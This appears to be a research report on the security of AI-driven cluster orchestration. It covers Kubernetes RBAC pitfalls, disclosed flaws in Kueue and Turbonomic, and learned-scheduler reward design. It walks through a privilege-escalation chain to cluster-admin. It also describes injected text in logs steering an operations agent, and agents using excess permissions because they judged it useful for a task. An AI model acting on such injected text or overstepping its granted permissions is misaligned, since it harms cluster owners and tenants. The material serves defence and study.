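# Security of AI-driven orchestration: misconfiguration and unintended privilege escalation

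## What does an AI-driven orchestrator do, and with what authority?

An orchestrator is software that configures workloads, keeps them running and decides where they run on a cluster, which is a group of machines managed as one. Large online services consist of many small programs that start, fail and move too often for people to place by hand, so they depend on orchestrators. The most widely used orchestrator is Kubernetes, which is open-source.

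Conventional orchestrators follow rules that engineers wrote. In an AI-driven orchestrator, a trained model makes some of the decisions, such as which machine gets a job, how much memory a service receives, and how to repair a fault. The harm a wrong decision can do depends heavily on the model's permissions. For example, a model that can only reorder a queue may delay work, but if it acted through an administrator's account, it could delete a database.

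### One workload's path through Kubernetes

Suppose a web shop uses a deployment program to start a new payment service on a Kubernetes cluster. The program sends a request to the API server, the component through which people and programs read and change the cluster's state. The request describes a pod, which is one or more containers that Kubernetes runs as a unit. Each container packages a program with the files it needs. The request also specifies a namespace, a named partition of the cluster that separates teams or tenants (customers who share the machines).

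The API server first identifies who sent the request. According to the Kubernetes documentation, it tries its authentication modules in turn until one accepts the client's certificate or token, and rejects the request if none does. Programs act under service accounts, which are objects in the cluster. Kubernetes has no such object for people and relies on the username that the authentication module supplies.

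The server then decides whether to authorize the request by comparing the username, requested action and affected object with its policies. It usually does this under role-based access control (RBAC), which grants permissions to roles and binds roles to identities. Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization* describes a role as a list of resources, such as pods, and the verbs allowed on them, such as get, create or delete. A Role applies within one namespace, while a ClusterRole can apply across all namespaces and to resources outside any namespace, such as the cluster's machines. A binding attaches the role to a user, group or service account.

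The scope of the binding matters as much as the content of the role. If a ClusterRole allows reading Secrets, the objects in which Kubernetes stores passwords and tokens, a RoleBinding lets its holder read the Secrets in one namespace, while a ClusterRoleBinding lets the holder read those in every namespace. RBAC has no "deny" rules, so an administrator who wants to withdraw a permission has to find and narrow every grant that contains it. Rules may also contain wildcards, which automatically cover resource types added to the cluster later.

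A request that passes authorization then goes through admission control, which can reject or alter it before it takes effect. Admission modules can inspect the contents of the object, such as which container image the payment service uses, but authorization modules cannot. Where an administrator has configured several authorization modules, approval from one is enough to let the request through, whereas a refusal from any admission module stops it. Requests that only read an object skip admission control, which is a significant gap for AI controllers because they spend much of their time reading.

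The API server then validates the object and writes it to the cluster's store. A separate audit log can record who did what. At this point the payment service is still only a description of a desired state. Programs called controllers turn such descriptions into running programs by repeatedly comparing the system's desired state with its actual state and acting on the difference.

The scheduler is the part of an orchestrator that assigns each workload to a machine or decides when it may start. In Kubernetes, the default scheduler watches for pods that have not yet been assigned to a machine, called a node. It filters out nodes that cannot take the pod, for example because they have too little free memory, and scores the rest. It picks the node with the highest score, breaking ties at random. It then reports its choice to the API server, a step called binding, and an agent on that node starts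 the containers.

Administrators can replace this scheduler with their own or change only how it scores nodes. According to Kubernetes' *Scheduling Framework*, scoring plug-ins rank only the nodes that passed filtering, and the scheduler combines their scores using configured weights. A learned model added as a scoring plug-in is therefore still limited by the existing filters, while one that replaces the whole scheduler has to apply the filters itself.

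The payment service also has an identity once it is running. Kubernetes gives every pod a service account, by default a generic one that belongs to the namespace, and places a token for that account inside the pod. According to Kubernetes' *Service Accounts*, these tokens have been short-lived and automatically renewed since version 1.22; earlier versions supplied long-lived ones. The default account starts with almost no permissions, but any permission an administrator adds to it becomes available to every pod in the namespace that does not specify another account. The payment service can use its token to send its own requests to the API server, which puts them through the same checks.

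An AI controller inside the cluster is a program with a service account. It can do what the roles bound to that account allow, regardless of the quality of its judgement. The built-in components work the same way. The default scheduler has its own role, and each built-in controller can run under a separate account. If an administrator leaves that option off, all of those controllers share one credential, which must have all of their roles.

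### Three kinds of AI controller

AI controllers differ in how much they read and how much they can change. A learned scheduler gets its decision rule from data or from reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. An AI resource manager resizes or moves running workloads. An operations agent is a language model that uses tools to diagnose, configure or repair running systems.

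| Kind | What it reads | What it can change | Permission it needs in Kubernetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned scheduler | Free capacity; the waiting jobs and their demands | When a job starts, where it runs, how many workers it gets | Binding pods to nodes |
| AI resource manager | Load, response times, state of machines and network | Processor and memory shares, number of copies, location | Updating or removing workloads |
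| Operations agent | Logs, metrics, traces, tickets, manuals, configuration files | Anything its tools can reach, including settings and access policies | Whatever the accounts behind its tools hold |

Learned schedulers are the oldest of the three and have the narrowest authority. *Resource Management with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2016) presented DeepRM, a neural network whose inputs were the current allocation of processor and memory, the demands of the first ten waiting jobs and a count of the rest. It could start one of those ten jobs or pass. If it picked a job that did not fit, the simulation moved to the next time step. DeepRM matched or beat standard rules such as "shortest job first", but only in simulation, on synthetic jobs and with the whole cluster treated as one pool of resources. Mao and colleagues conceded that simple rules are often easier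 to explain, understand and verify.

In 2019 two of DeepRM's designers, Hongzi Mao and Mohammad Alizadeh, presented Decima with other colleagues. It ran on real machines and scheduled jobs for Spark, which processes large data sets in parallel and splits each job into stages that depend on one another. For every stage, Decima read the number of remaining tasks, their average duration, the number of worker processes on the stage, the number available and whether those were already local to the job. It then chose the stage to run next and set an upper limit on workers for that stage's job. *Learning Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters* (Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, 2018) reports that, in tests on a 25-node cluster, Decima cut average job completion time by at least 21 per cent compared with hand-tuned rules.

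Decima's interface limited its authority. The network could choose only among stages whose inputs were ready, while Spark started and removed the worker processes. Decima could not read a password or change an access rule, because none of the network's outputs represented such an action. A bad choice could still slow a job or leave it with too few workers.

Resource managers have broader permissions, which RBAC defines rather coarsely because a rule covers a resource and a verb, not the individual fields of an object. A manager that can update a workload to raise its memory limit can therefore usually also change the program the workload runs, unless the administrator can grant a narrower sub-resource or admission control rejects the change. Two resource managers from 2025 use language models. IntentContinuum adjusts machines or the network based on their state and on measurements of application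 performance. DIRA-LDT recommends allocations for small services and tests them against capacity and latency limits before anything changes.

An operations agent's reach depends on its tools, so the label "agent" is a poor guide to its authority. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such agents in network and IT operations, defines each level of autonomy by three sets, in simplified notation $(R, W, G)$. $R$ holds the tools that only query, $W$ the tools that can change something, and $G$ the gates that the agent cannot bypass, such as policy checks, human approval or a trial on a small share of traffic. The survey also divides write access into proposing a change and executing it, so an agent may draft a new configuration without being allowed to apply it. Under this definition, the same language model can have the lowest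 level of autonomy in one company and nearly the highest in another. The survey found fairly strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose, and much less complete evidence for agents that change configurations or run in a closed loop.

### Specifying an action and having the authority to carry it out

The most detailed account of where models sit in this process comes from Wu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Rely on Language Models to Orchestrate Services*, a systematic review of 39 primary studies. It covers language models only, so schedulers like DeepRM and Decima fall outside it, and its setting is the "edge–cloud continuum", meaning data centres together with smaller machines close to users. Wu and colleagues break orchestration into eight steps. For a payment service that slows down after an update, the steps might look like this:

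1. Observe: collect response times, logs and the list of recent changes.
2. Interpret: turn that evidence into a diagnosis, here that the new version uses too much memory.
3. Generate: draft possible remedies, such as more memory or a return to the old version.
4. Validate: test each remedy against the available capacity and the cluster's policies.
5. Select: choose one remedy.
6. Authorize: permit it, within a defined scope.
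7. Act: apply the change.
8. Monitor and recover: see whether response times improve, and retry, reverse or escalate if they do not.

Real systems merge, skip or repeat steps. Separating the steps is useful because a model may take part in some and not others. Wu and colleagues call a model's role "decision-enabling" when it supplies evidence, objectives or candidates from which a person or another program chooses, and "decision-direct" when it specifies the action itself. Neither role determines who has authority. A model can write a complete repair plan, including every parameter, without having the right to select, approve or execute it.

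In the reviewed studies, models interpret requests, generate candidates and propose repairs, while other components usually enforce the limits and carry out privileged operations. LLMSched, a cloud scheduler, passes the model's suggested schedules to a conventional optimiser that applies the resource constraints. AIOpsLab, a test environment for operations agents, places an intermediary between an agent's requests and the infrastructure. ARM is among the systems that give the agent the most authority. It lets the agent select and invoke repairs itself, but only through a restricted interface on which administrators can require approval for particular actions. Wu and colleagues found no study that supports more authority than this kind of bounded control.

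The main limit of that finding is that it comes from published research, much of it prototypes, so it cannot show how much authority companies give to agents in their own clusters. The reviewers also compared the studies qualitatively and did not count designs, so "usually" cannot be converted into a percentage. Their search began with 1,808 records from 2023 to July 2026, and 1,200 remained after they removed duplicates and did a first mechanical screening. A language model then assessed each record's title and abstract twice, with different prompts, and a record advanced only if both assessments were confidently positive. Two assessments by the same model may share the same errors, so this filter may have dropped relevant work. The reviewers read the remaining 421 papers themselves and followed citations to find others.

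The production use that the review found mostly concerned diagnosis and alert handling. For example, Microsoft's RCACopilot has a component for collecting diagnostic information that has had long-term use. Studies in which a model's output changed a system mostly took place on controlled testbeds, where completing an action did not always fix the fault. In tests of a system named AIM, the generated repair procedures completed 71.9 per cent of their tasks, but only 25 per cent of the repairs succeeded.

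Separating the model that proposes actions from the component that executes them protects a cluster only if the executor can refuse. Wu and colleagues make the related point that review by a model, whether the same one or another, is not equivalent to an external check by a solver, a policy engine or a person. Kubernetes does not provide such a check by itself. When an executor forwards a model's proposal, the API server checks the executor's account but has no record of the log line, ticket or user request that led to the proposal.

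### How authority goes wrong

A misconfiguration is a setting that the system accepts as valid but leaves it less secure than its owner intended. For example, an administrator might assign a Secret-reading role with a ClusterRoleBinding when a RoleBinding would have been enough. This exposes the passwords in every namespace, and the administrator sees no error message.

Privilege escalation means gaining permissions beyond those that an identity should have. The Kubernetes API server blocks the direct route by preventing users from creating a role that contains permissions they lack, unless an administrator has explicitly exempted them. Indirect routes through ordinary permissions are harder to see. For example, the built-in "edit" role does not let its holders modify roles, but they can start a pod under any service account in the namespace and use that account's permissions.

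A confused deputy is a privileged program that a less privileged party induces to misuse its authority. The name comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which based it on an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there let users choose a file for its debugging output, and it could write to the system's billing file, which ordinary users could not. Lecture slides also titled *The Confused Deputy* explain that if a user chooses the billing file for debugging output, the operating system confirms that the compiler has permission to write there, and the compiler overwrites the billing records. The access checks worked as designed, but the compiler held authority from both its user and the system, and nothing tied a given write to one or the other. In a cluster, an operations agent with rights over all namespaces becomes a confused deputy if text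 in one tenant's logs leads it to delete another tenant's workload.

Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions its task needs. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included it in their 1975 design principles for protecting information in computer systems. For example, a resource manager that serves one team would get an account that can update workloads in that team's namespace but cannot read Secrets anywhere. Least privilege limits the effects of a model's bad proposal or a tenant's planted misleading text, but it does not prevent either.

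Researchers have rarely tested whether model-driven orchestration withstands these failures. Wu and colleagues distinguish whether a model can help secure a system from whether the process that the model takes part in is itself secure. They found studies that tested the first question. LLM2policy, for example, generates rules about which services may communicate, and its developers deployed the rules and simulated attacks to see whether the rules blocked unauthorised traffic. Other studies measured how well models detect misconfigurations or classify threats.

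There is little evidence on the second question, because the reviewed studies seldom report adversarial tests with malicious requests, falsified telemetry (the logs, metrics and traces that a running system emits), hijacked tools, leaked information or privilege escalation through the model's own actions. Checking the form of the output would not catch all of these. Wu and colleagues warn that malicious material in the data a model reads can lead it to produce a well-formed but unauthorised request. Some designers did limit exposure. The monitoring system LEMON, for example, avoids generating executable queries, partly to reduce the risk that instructions hidden in data will steer the model.

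## How can permission to run workloads grow into control of a cluster?

A service account may be able to do more than the roles bound to it directly allow, because some routine permissions let it use other, more powerful accounts. Permission to create a workload is one of these, and an AI resource manager or operations agent may need it to add copies of a service or replace a broken one.

### Borrowing another account's rights

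A request to create a pod specifies the program to run and can also specify a service account. The API server checks that the requester may create pods in that namespace, but RBAC doesn't separately check whether the requester may use that account. Once the pod starts, the requester's program can read the account's token and use it to send requests as that account.

Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* warns that permission to create workloads implicitly grants the API access of every service account in the namespace. A new pod can also mount the namespace's Secrets, configuration data and storage volumes. The warning also applies to objects that create pods indirectly, such as a Job, which runs a pod until its task is finished, or a Deployment, which keeps a set number of copies running. A resource manager that can update a Deployment to change its memory limit has much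 the same power, because the same object also specifies the service account.

For this reason Kubernetes advises administrators to put workloads that need different levels of trust into different namespaces, and to regard boundaries inside a namespace as weak. Even the boundary between namespaces fails if a user can start a "privileged" pod, which runs with few barriers between it and the machine, or node, that hosts it. The user can then gain access to the node and possibly further permissions. Administrators can block privileged pods with an admission check called Pod Security, but that check does not restrict which service account a pod uses, so a user can still gain permissions through a service account's token.

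### The barrier against granting rights one lacks

Several other permissions let their holder gain more than their names suggest. The good-practice page lists these among them:

| Permission | What its holder can gain |
|---|---|
| List or watch Secrets | The contents of the Secrets, exactly as with "get" |
| Create tokens for service accounts | A working token for an existing account |
| Impersonate | The rights of another user |
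| Bind | A role containing rights the holder lacks, attached to an account of the holder's choice |
| Escalate | A new role containing rights the holder lacks |
| Request and approve client certificates | An identity under any name, including that of a Kubernetes component |
| Create persistent volumes | Access to a machine's file system through a pod |
| Modify a namespace's labels | A looser security policy for that namespace, in clusters that select policies by label |

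Administrators might not realize that when an account lists Secrets, the API server returns their contents as well as their names. Kubernetes suggests that administrators work from a weak account and impersonate a stronger one when necessary, which reduces accidental changes. This does not protect against an attacker who obtains the weak account, since the attacker can impersonate the stronger one too.

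The API server stops an account from granting rights it lacks, unless the account has the "escalate" or "bind" permission. These exemptions exist because some programs have to set up access for others. An installer, for example, may need to give a new application rights that the installer never uses itself.

This barrier applies only to changes in roles and bindings. Starting a pod under a powerful account or reading a token from a Secret changes neither, so the API server handles both as ordinary requests. An account can therefore use a pod to obtain rights that the API server would refuse to add to its role.

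### Effective permissions

An identity's *listed* permissions are those in the roles bound to it. Its *effective* permissions are everything it can obtain by using the listed ones, then using whatever those yield, and so on until nothing new turns up. Let $L$ be the listed permissions, and let $g(S)$ be the permissions that someone holding the set $S$ could acquire in one step, for example by starting a pod or reading a token. Then

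$$S_0 = L, \qquad S_{k+1} = S_k \cup g(S_k),$$

and the effective permissions are the set at which this sequence stops growing. Admission control can shrink $g$ by rejecting some of the steps. A software flaw can enlarge it.

Consider a fictional cluster in which three accounts each hold one permission:

| Account | Listed permission | Why an administrator granted it |
|---|---|---|
| `scaler`, an AI resource manager | Create pods in the namespace `ops` | To start extra copies of services |
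| `backup`, a tool in `ops` | Read Secrets in all namespaces | To copy them to storage |
| `installer`, a setup tool | Bind any ClusterRole to any account | To give new teams access |

Suppose also that a Secret somewhere in the cluster holds a long-lived token for `installer`. An attacker who controls `scaler` can then proceed as follows:

1. $S_0$ contains only the creation of pods in `ops`.
2. The attacker starts a pod in `ops` under the `backup` account, so $S_1$ also contains reading every Secret.
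3. Among the Secrets is the token for `installer`, so $S_2$ also contains binding any ClusterRole.
4. The attacker binds `cluster-admin`, the built-in role that permits everything, to `scaler`. $S_3$ is full control of the cluster.

The API server would approve every request in this sequence, and an administrator who reviewed the role of `scaler` would find only one permission, in one namespace. One change to `backup` would keep the attacker from reaching the token, either letting it read Secrets only in `ops` or running it in a namespace where `scaler` could not create pods.

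Tools that inspect roles one at a time are poorly suited to finding such chains. *Why your RBAC linter misses privilege escalation chains* (Giordano, 2026) discusses kube-linter, a Kubernetes configuration checker that catches wildcards, bindings to `cluster-admin` and excessive access to Secrets, but misses indirect escalation. In the example, it might flag `backup`, while `scaler` would look harmless. IBM's *Bloodhound-Kube* describes a tool that represents accounts, roles, pods and Secrets as a graph, so that an analyst can look for accounts with a short path to cluster administration.

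### A job queue open to every user

In September 2025 Red Hat disclosed a flaw in OpenShift AI, its platform for developing and running AI models on Kubernetes, that gave any authenticated account a path to cluster administration. The platform includes Kueue, a scheduler that queues jobs and decides when each may start. People who submit work to Kueue need permission to create Jobs, so OpenShift AI supplied a ClusterRole that granted it, and bound that role to `system:authenticated`, a built-in group that contains every identity the API server has authenticated.

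According to Red Hat's bug tracker, the binding let all of these identities, including the low-privileged service accounts behind data scientists' workbenches, create Jobs in any namespace. An attacker with such an account could create a Job in the namespace of an OpenShift component and run it under that component's powerful service account. The Job could then send the account's token to the attacker, who could use it to compromise stronger accounts and eventually gain root access, meaning unrestricted control, on the machines that run the cluster's control software.

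The permission to create Jobs looked modest, but it effectively gave access to every service account in the cluster that a Job could use. Kueue's queueing decisions did not contribute to the flaw. Red Hat fixed it by removing the binding and letting administrators grant job creation to particular users or groups as needed. A RoleBinding in each team's own namespace would have confined a malicious user to the service accounts in that namespace.

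Red Hat's advisory *CVE-2025-10725* gives the flaw 9.9 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a score in the "critical" range. Red Hat nevertheless rated the flaw "Important", one level below its own top rating, because a remote attacker needs at least minimal authentication. That requirement stops outsiders without an account, but it protects a shared AI platform less, because every data scientist has an account and a single compromised notebook would have been enough to exploit the flaw.

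Three Red Hat employees, Jon Weiser, Oleg Sushchenko and Raul Bringas, discovered the flaw. According to MITRE's catalogue entry, *Openshift-ai* (2025), Red Hat received the report on 19 September 2025 and made it public on 29 September. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) assessed the flaw a day later and recorded a "total" technical impact and no exploitation. Such an early assessment provides little evidence of what attackers did afterwards.

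Red Hat initially told customers to revoke the faulty binding, but revised its advice on 6 October, as The Hacker News (2025) reported. It now told customers on versions 2.19 and later who could not yet install the fix to first mark the binding so that OpenShift AI's operator would stop managing it, and then point it at a group that did not exist. Red Hat probably changed the advice because an operator restores the state it has been programmed to maintain, so it could have recreated a binding that an administrator had deleted. Red Hat also warned customers to make sure that the group did not exist, because its members would otherwise get the same dangerous permission.

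Google's own Kubernetes service had a problem with the same built-in group, `system:authenticated`. By the time Orca Security publicised the risk in January 2024, Google had blocked binding the group to `cluster-admin` in version 1.28 and later, and had begun notifying customers who might be vulnerable. Orca pointed out that customers could still bind the group to many other roles. Blocking `cluster-admin` alone would not have stopped a binding to a role like Kueue's, which let users create jobs, though they would have needed further steps to take control of the cluster.

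In *Guarding the gates*, McCune and Savla (2026) of the monitoring company Datadog searched RBAC bindings in more than 65,000 clusters for dangerous permissions granted to `system:authenticated`. They also checked `system:anonymous` and `system:unauthenticated`, two built-in identities that cover requests without valid credentials. A dangerous grant to either of these two would remove the login requirement on which Red Hat based its "Important" rating.

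### A metrics agent that could read every Secret

Turbonomic, a resource manager sold by IBM, analyses measurements of application performance and plans how to use computing resources more efficiently. On Kubernetes, an agent called Prometurbo collects some of those measurements from the monitoring system Prometheus.

IBM's *Security Bulletin* (2026) disclosed on 24 April that the agent granted excessive permissions across the whole cluster, including unrestricted read access to all Secrets (CVE-2026-6389). An attacker who compromised the agent's operator or its service account could steal credentials, use them to gain further permissions and potentially take over the cluster. IBM fixed the flaw in version 8.18.0 and listed no workaround for the affected versions, 8.16.0 to 8.17.6.

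Prometurbo collects performance figures, which does not require access to every password in the cluster. Its permissions would be dangerous even if it could not change workloads itself, because an attacker could use them to steal the credentials of accounts that can. An administrator who classed it as low-risk because it only gathers data would have been wrong.

IBM scored the flaw at 8.8. It rated the flaw as requiring local access, while Red Hat rated the Kueue flaw as open to attack over the network, but the two ratings match on every other factor in the score. The difference fits the two cases, because any user of OpenShift AI already had the dangerous permission, while an attacker on a Turbonomic cluster first had to take over the component that held it.

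The score also depends on a judgement about the flaw's scope. IBM entered it as "changed", which means that an attack on the faulty component affects resources outside that component's security authority. If only the scope were switched to "unchanged", the CVSS formula would give 7.8. Someone could defend the lower score by arguing that the cluster's Secrets were already within the agent's authority, since its role allowed it to read them. An administrator deciding how urgently to update faces a possible full takeover under either score.

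MITRE's *IBM Turbonomic Prometurbo agent used by IBM Turbonomic Application Resource Management* (2026) includes an assessment dated 1 May 2026, in which CISA again recorded no exploitation and rated the technical impact as total.

In both cases, people gave overly broad permissions to the software around an automated scheduler and an automated resource manager. No model chose to escalate its privileges, and a better scheduling algorithm or a more cautious model would not have fixed either flaw. The cases matter for AI-driven orchestration because a learned controller installed with the same bindings would have the same permissions.

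### When "get" allows more than reading

Monitoring software is also involved in a dispute over whether Kubernetes itself has a flaw. The kubelet, the agent that starts containers on each node, has its own interface for metrics, logs and commands. Monitoring tools need the metrics and logs, so administrators often grant the tools' service accounts the verb "get" on `nodes/proxy`, the resource through which Kubernetes gives access to that interface.

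Security researcher Graham Helton reported that an account with this permission can run commands in any pod on the nodes it can reach. Running a command in a pod should require the verb "create", but a client can ask for a two-way connection, which begins as an ordinary web read request. The kubelet checks for "get" when the connection opens and does not check whether the account may run the command that follows. Helton confirmed the behaviour on Kubernetes 1.34 and 1.35, and counted 69 affected Helm charts, which are packages for installing applications on Kubernetes. IT-Connect's *Kubernetes : cette vulnérabilité permet une exécution de code à distance* lists Prometheus, Grafana, Datadog and Trivy among the affected products.

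Helton submitted his report on 1 November 2025. According to IT-Connect, the Kubernetes security team replied on 23 January 2026 that the behaviour was working as intended and would not receive a CVE number. *Your Monitoring Stack Just Became a RCE Vector*, from the security vendor Edera, summarises the maintainers' view that `nodes/proxy` has always been a privileged resource and that the proper remedy is a set of narrower permissions for the kubelet's interface. At the time, the maintainers expected these permissions to become generally available in Kubernetes 1.36, in April 2026.

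Both sides agree on what the permission allows but disagree on whether the missing check is a defect in Kubernetes or the mistake lies with those who grant the permission. The maintainers can point out that `nodes/proxy` gives access to an interface built partly for running commands. But administrators use verbs to express their intentions in RBAC, and "get" means reading almost everywhere else. The 69 charts suggest that many experienced developers either assumed it meant the same here or had no narrower permission to request.

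On 28 January, five days after the reply, the maintainers did strengthen the good-practice page's warnings about the resource. The page states that "get" on `nodes/proxy` "is not a read-only permission" and that this route bypasses audit logging and admission control. An intruder could therefore run commands without leaving the usual record in the cluster's audit log, and no admission policy would stop them.

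The dispute shows a weakness in dividing an operations agent's tools into those that query and those that change things, as Bilal and colleagues do in their levels of autonomy. A tool that only fetches logs counts as a query tool, but if its account holds `nodes/proxy`, anyone who obtains the account's token can run commands. Narrower kubelet permissions can solve this in a cluster, but only if the developers of its monitoring tools adopt them and its administrators revoke the old grant.

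### How common are excessive permissions?

In the most detailed survey, *Take Over the Whole Cluster* (2023), Yang, Shen and colleagues examined third-party applications that extend Kubernetes. They called a permission excessive if it was unrelated to the application's normal functions. Their scanning tool looked for three routes from control of one node to control of the cluster: through a component that the application runs on every node, through another component of the same application, or through a different application.

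KubeVirt, which manages virtual machines inside a cluster, shows how two excessive permissions can combine. One of its components runs on every node and could modify any node in the cluster, although it needed to manage only its own. Another, the operator, could list every Secret in the cluster, although it needed only a few from its own namespace. An attacker who controlled one node could use the first component's credentials to alter the other nodes so that Kubernetes, with its scheduler working normally, moved the operator to the attacker's node. The attacker could then use the operator's credentials to read all the Secrets, including a cluster administrator's token if one existed.

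Yang and colleagues scanned all 153 projects listed by the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts Kubernetes, and found potential risks in 51, a third of them. They also found vulnerable applications in the Kubernetes services of four large cloud providers: nine at Alibaba, three each at Google and Amazon, and two at Microsoft. Their reports led to eight CVEs and a $1,337 reward from Google.

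The one-third figure applies to an attacker who already controls a node, for instance after breaking into an application and escaping from its container. Yang and colleagues argue that this scenario is realistic because both steps have happened in practice, and because cloud providers recommend separate nodes to isolate customers. The figure does not show that an ordinary user could take over a cluster running any of the 51 projects, as one could with the Kueue flaw. It is also three years old, and the developers have had time to respond.

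Researchers at Palo Alto Networks, a security company, had found a similar problem in 2022. Of the popular Kubernetes platforms they reviewed, 62.5 per cent distributed privileged credentials to every node. In half of the platforms, an attacker who escaped from a single container could take over the cluster.

Attackers can sometimes use an operator's permissions without stealing its credentials. *Breaking the Bulkhead* (2025) describes how a tenant can send an operator a forged request and make it act in another tenant's namespace, an example of a confused deputy attack. The paper reports this weakness in more than 14 per cent of operators, and Google and Red Hat were among the vendors that confirmed cases. The flaw is in the operator's code, which accepts the request, but the damage is possible only because operators usually hold substantial permissions across namespaces.

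*OperTraitors* (Yakim, 2026), from Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, presents OperTraitor, a tool that uses a language model to look for excess permissions. It reads the RBAC configuration of operators installed in a cluster or offered in OperatorHub, a public catalogue. It then compares each operator's documented functions with the permissions it receives and calculates a risk score from the difference. Yakim found abandoned operators with overly broad permissions still in the catalogue. He also reports that developers frequently grant wildcard permissions so that installation goes smoothly.

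Yakim found the Turbonomic flaw with OperTraitor's help, so the tool has at least one confirmed success. But its method relies on documentation that may leave out a function that needs a permission, and the language model may misjudge what a documented function requires. A high score is therefore a reason for an engineer to look more closely. Unit 42's parent company sells products that address the problem, so independent replication would be useful.

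Yakim expects excessive permissions to become more dangerous as developers build operators around AI agents. A conventional operator uses only the permissions its code calls for, so an unnecessary one usually goes unused unless an attacker takes over or tricks the operator. An agent that composes its own actions could use that permission by mistake, or because it judged that this would help with its task. The confirmed flaws in Kueue and Turbonomic do not test this prediction, because in both cases the danger came from a human attacker using permissions that people had assigned.

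## Why might a learned scheduler choose an unsafe placement?

The flaws in Kueue and Turbonomic came from excessive permissions, but a learned scheduler that can only bind pods to nodes may still weaken security. Its placements determine which tenants share hardware, and its training optimises only for what its designers put in the reward, usually speed. If the reward omits isolation, the scheduler will place tenants on the same hardware whenever that makes jobs finish sooner.

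### Scheduling as reinforcement learning

Researchers usually write a reinforcement-learning problem as a Markov decision process, $(S, A, P, r, \gamma)$. For a scheduler that places jobs on machines, the parts are:

- $S$, the possible states, such as the free memory on every machine and the demands of the waiting jobs
- $A$, the actions, such as "put this job on machine 7"
- $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$
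- $r$, the reward, a number that the scheduler receives after each action
- $\gamma$, a discount factor of at most 1, which can give later rewards less weight

The policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to maximise the expected total reward, $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t]$. System managers supply the objective, and a neural network approximates the best choices because there are too many states to memorise (*Interpretable Modeling of Deep Reinforcement Learning Driven Scheduling*, 2024). The network therefore also has to act in states that never came up in training.

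DeepRM, the 2016 scheduler that chose which waiting job to start, used a reward based on slowdown. A job's slowdown is the time from its arrival to its completion, divided by the time it would need if it never had to wait. At each time step the reward was

$$r_t = -\sum_{j \in J_t} \frac{1}{T_j},$$

where $J_t$ is the set of unfinished jobs and $T_j$ is the ideal duration of job $j$. A job that needs 10 steps but takes 12 costs $12 \times \tfrac{1}{10} = 1.2$, which is its slowdown. With $\gamma = 1$, the total reward is minus the sum of all slowdowns.

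This sum of slowdowns has no term for who else is using a machine. If a scheduler that places jobs on particular machines used the same reward, two policies with equal slowdowns would score equally, even if one ran a bank's payment service on the same machine as a stranger's code. If sharing machines made jobs slightly faster, training would push the policy towards sharing. The reward has no term for fairness between users either. *DL2* (2019), which presents a learned scheduler for deep-learning clusters, minimised average completion time and suggested adding fairness as an extra term in the reward.

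### A choice between two machines

Suppose a scheduler must place one job. Machine A would give it a slowdown of 1.2, but an untrusted tenant uses the same hardware. Machine B is isolated and would give a slowdown of 1.5. If the reward is the negative of the slowdown, with no term for isolation, it is $-1.2$ for A and $-1.5$ for B, so the scheduler picks A.

The designers could subtract a penalty $\lambda$ whenever a job shares hardware with an untrusted tenant:

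$$R(A) = -1.2 - \lambda, \qquad R(B) = -1.5.$$

The scheduler now picks B only if $\lambda$ is greater than 0.3. A penalty of 0.5 would be enough here, but if B became busier and its slowdown rose to 2.0, the gap would be 0.8 and the scheduler would go back to A. The scheduler will share hardware whenever the time saved outweighs the penalty, so the penalty doesn't guarantee isolation.

A hard constraint removes A from the available actions before the scheduler compares rewards. The job then goes to B however slow B is, or waits if B is full. In Kubernetes, administrators can write such a constraint as a filter, which a learned scoring plug-in cannot override. *Learning to Score* (2026) also limits its model's role, partly for safety, by having it tune the weights of an existing scheduler's scoring functions rather than replace the scheduler. A filter still depends on correct information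 about which tenants are untrusted.

Weighted rewards can also hide what a controller is doing. In *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration*, Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) examined a learned autoscaler by Rossi and others, which changes the number and size of a service's copies. Its objective function weighted the service's performance target at 0.90, resources at 0.09 and the number of changes at 0.01. In an undisturbed test, the autoscaler made roughly 1,500 changes per test window, compared with 56 for a simple threshold rule, but this hardly affected its score. Khilji and colleagues argue that a requirement the system must always meet should not be one term in a reward, where the controller can trade it against others. Their argument concerns performance guarantees, but it applies at least as well to isolation, because moving a job after a password has leaked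 does not make the password secret again.

### What an attacker gains by sharing a machine

Programs in separate containers on one machine can still share a processor's cache, the small, fast memory that holds recently used data. In a side-channel attack called Prime+Probe, the attacker fills part of the cache, waits, and then checks which of its data another program has displaced. The pattern can reveal secrets such as encryption keys. The attacker must be running on the same machine as the victim, which is called co-location.

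Researchers first achieved co-location deliberately on Amazon's cloud in 2009. *Repttack* (2021), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2022, studied schedulers that let users state their applications' requirements, such as a type of hardware. When an attacker copied the victim's likely requirements, the attacker's programs tended to be placed on the same machines as the victim's. The co-location rate reached 50 per cent with one attacking program and 80 per cent with five, and trends were similar in a simulation and on a real cluster.

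Several of the same researchers then turned to serverless computing, in which customers upload small functions and the provider decides where each one runs. Shao, Nazari and colleagues (2025), in *Bit of a Close Talker*, assumed an attacker with an ordinary customer's access and no prior knowledge of the scheduler. The attacker first runs harmless functions and records which machines they land on, which reveals the placement rule. In a simulation with 1,000 servers, each of four rules gave the attacker a way in:

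| Placement rule | How it places functions | What worked for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Random | On any server, with no pattern | Running many functions, some of which land beside the victim |
| OpenWhisk, an open-source platform | On servers from a list computed for each function | Many separate functions, which cover many servers |
| Helper, modelled on Google Cloud Run | On the same servers repeatedly, with more added as load rises | Many separate functions, more than bursts of requests to one |
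| PASch, a research scheduler | Next to functions that need the same software packages | Matching the victim's packages, with success close to 100 per cent |

The rules that make placement predictable also make it efficient, since reusing a server saves start-up time and grouping functions by software package avoids loading the same files twice. Random placement removes the predictability but spreads the attacker's functions across the servers. *Kumo* (2026), which presents a simulator for such security questions, likewise found a high probability of co-location under random placement. In its simulations, Helper and OpenWhisk delayed the first co-location by several orders of magnitude relative to random placement.

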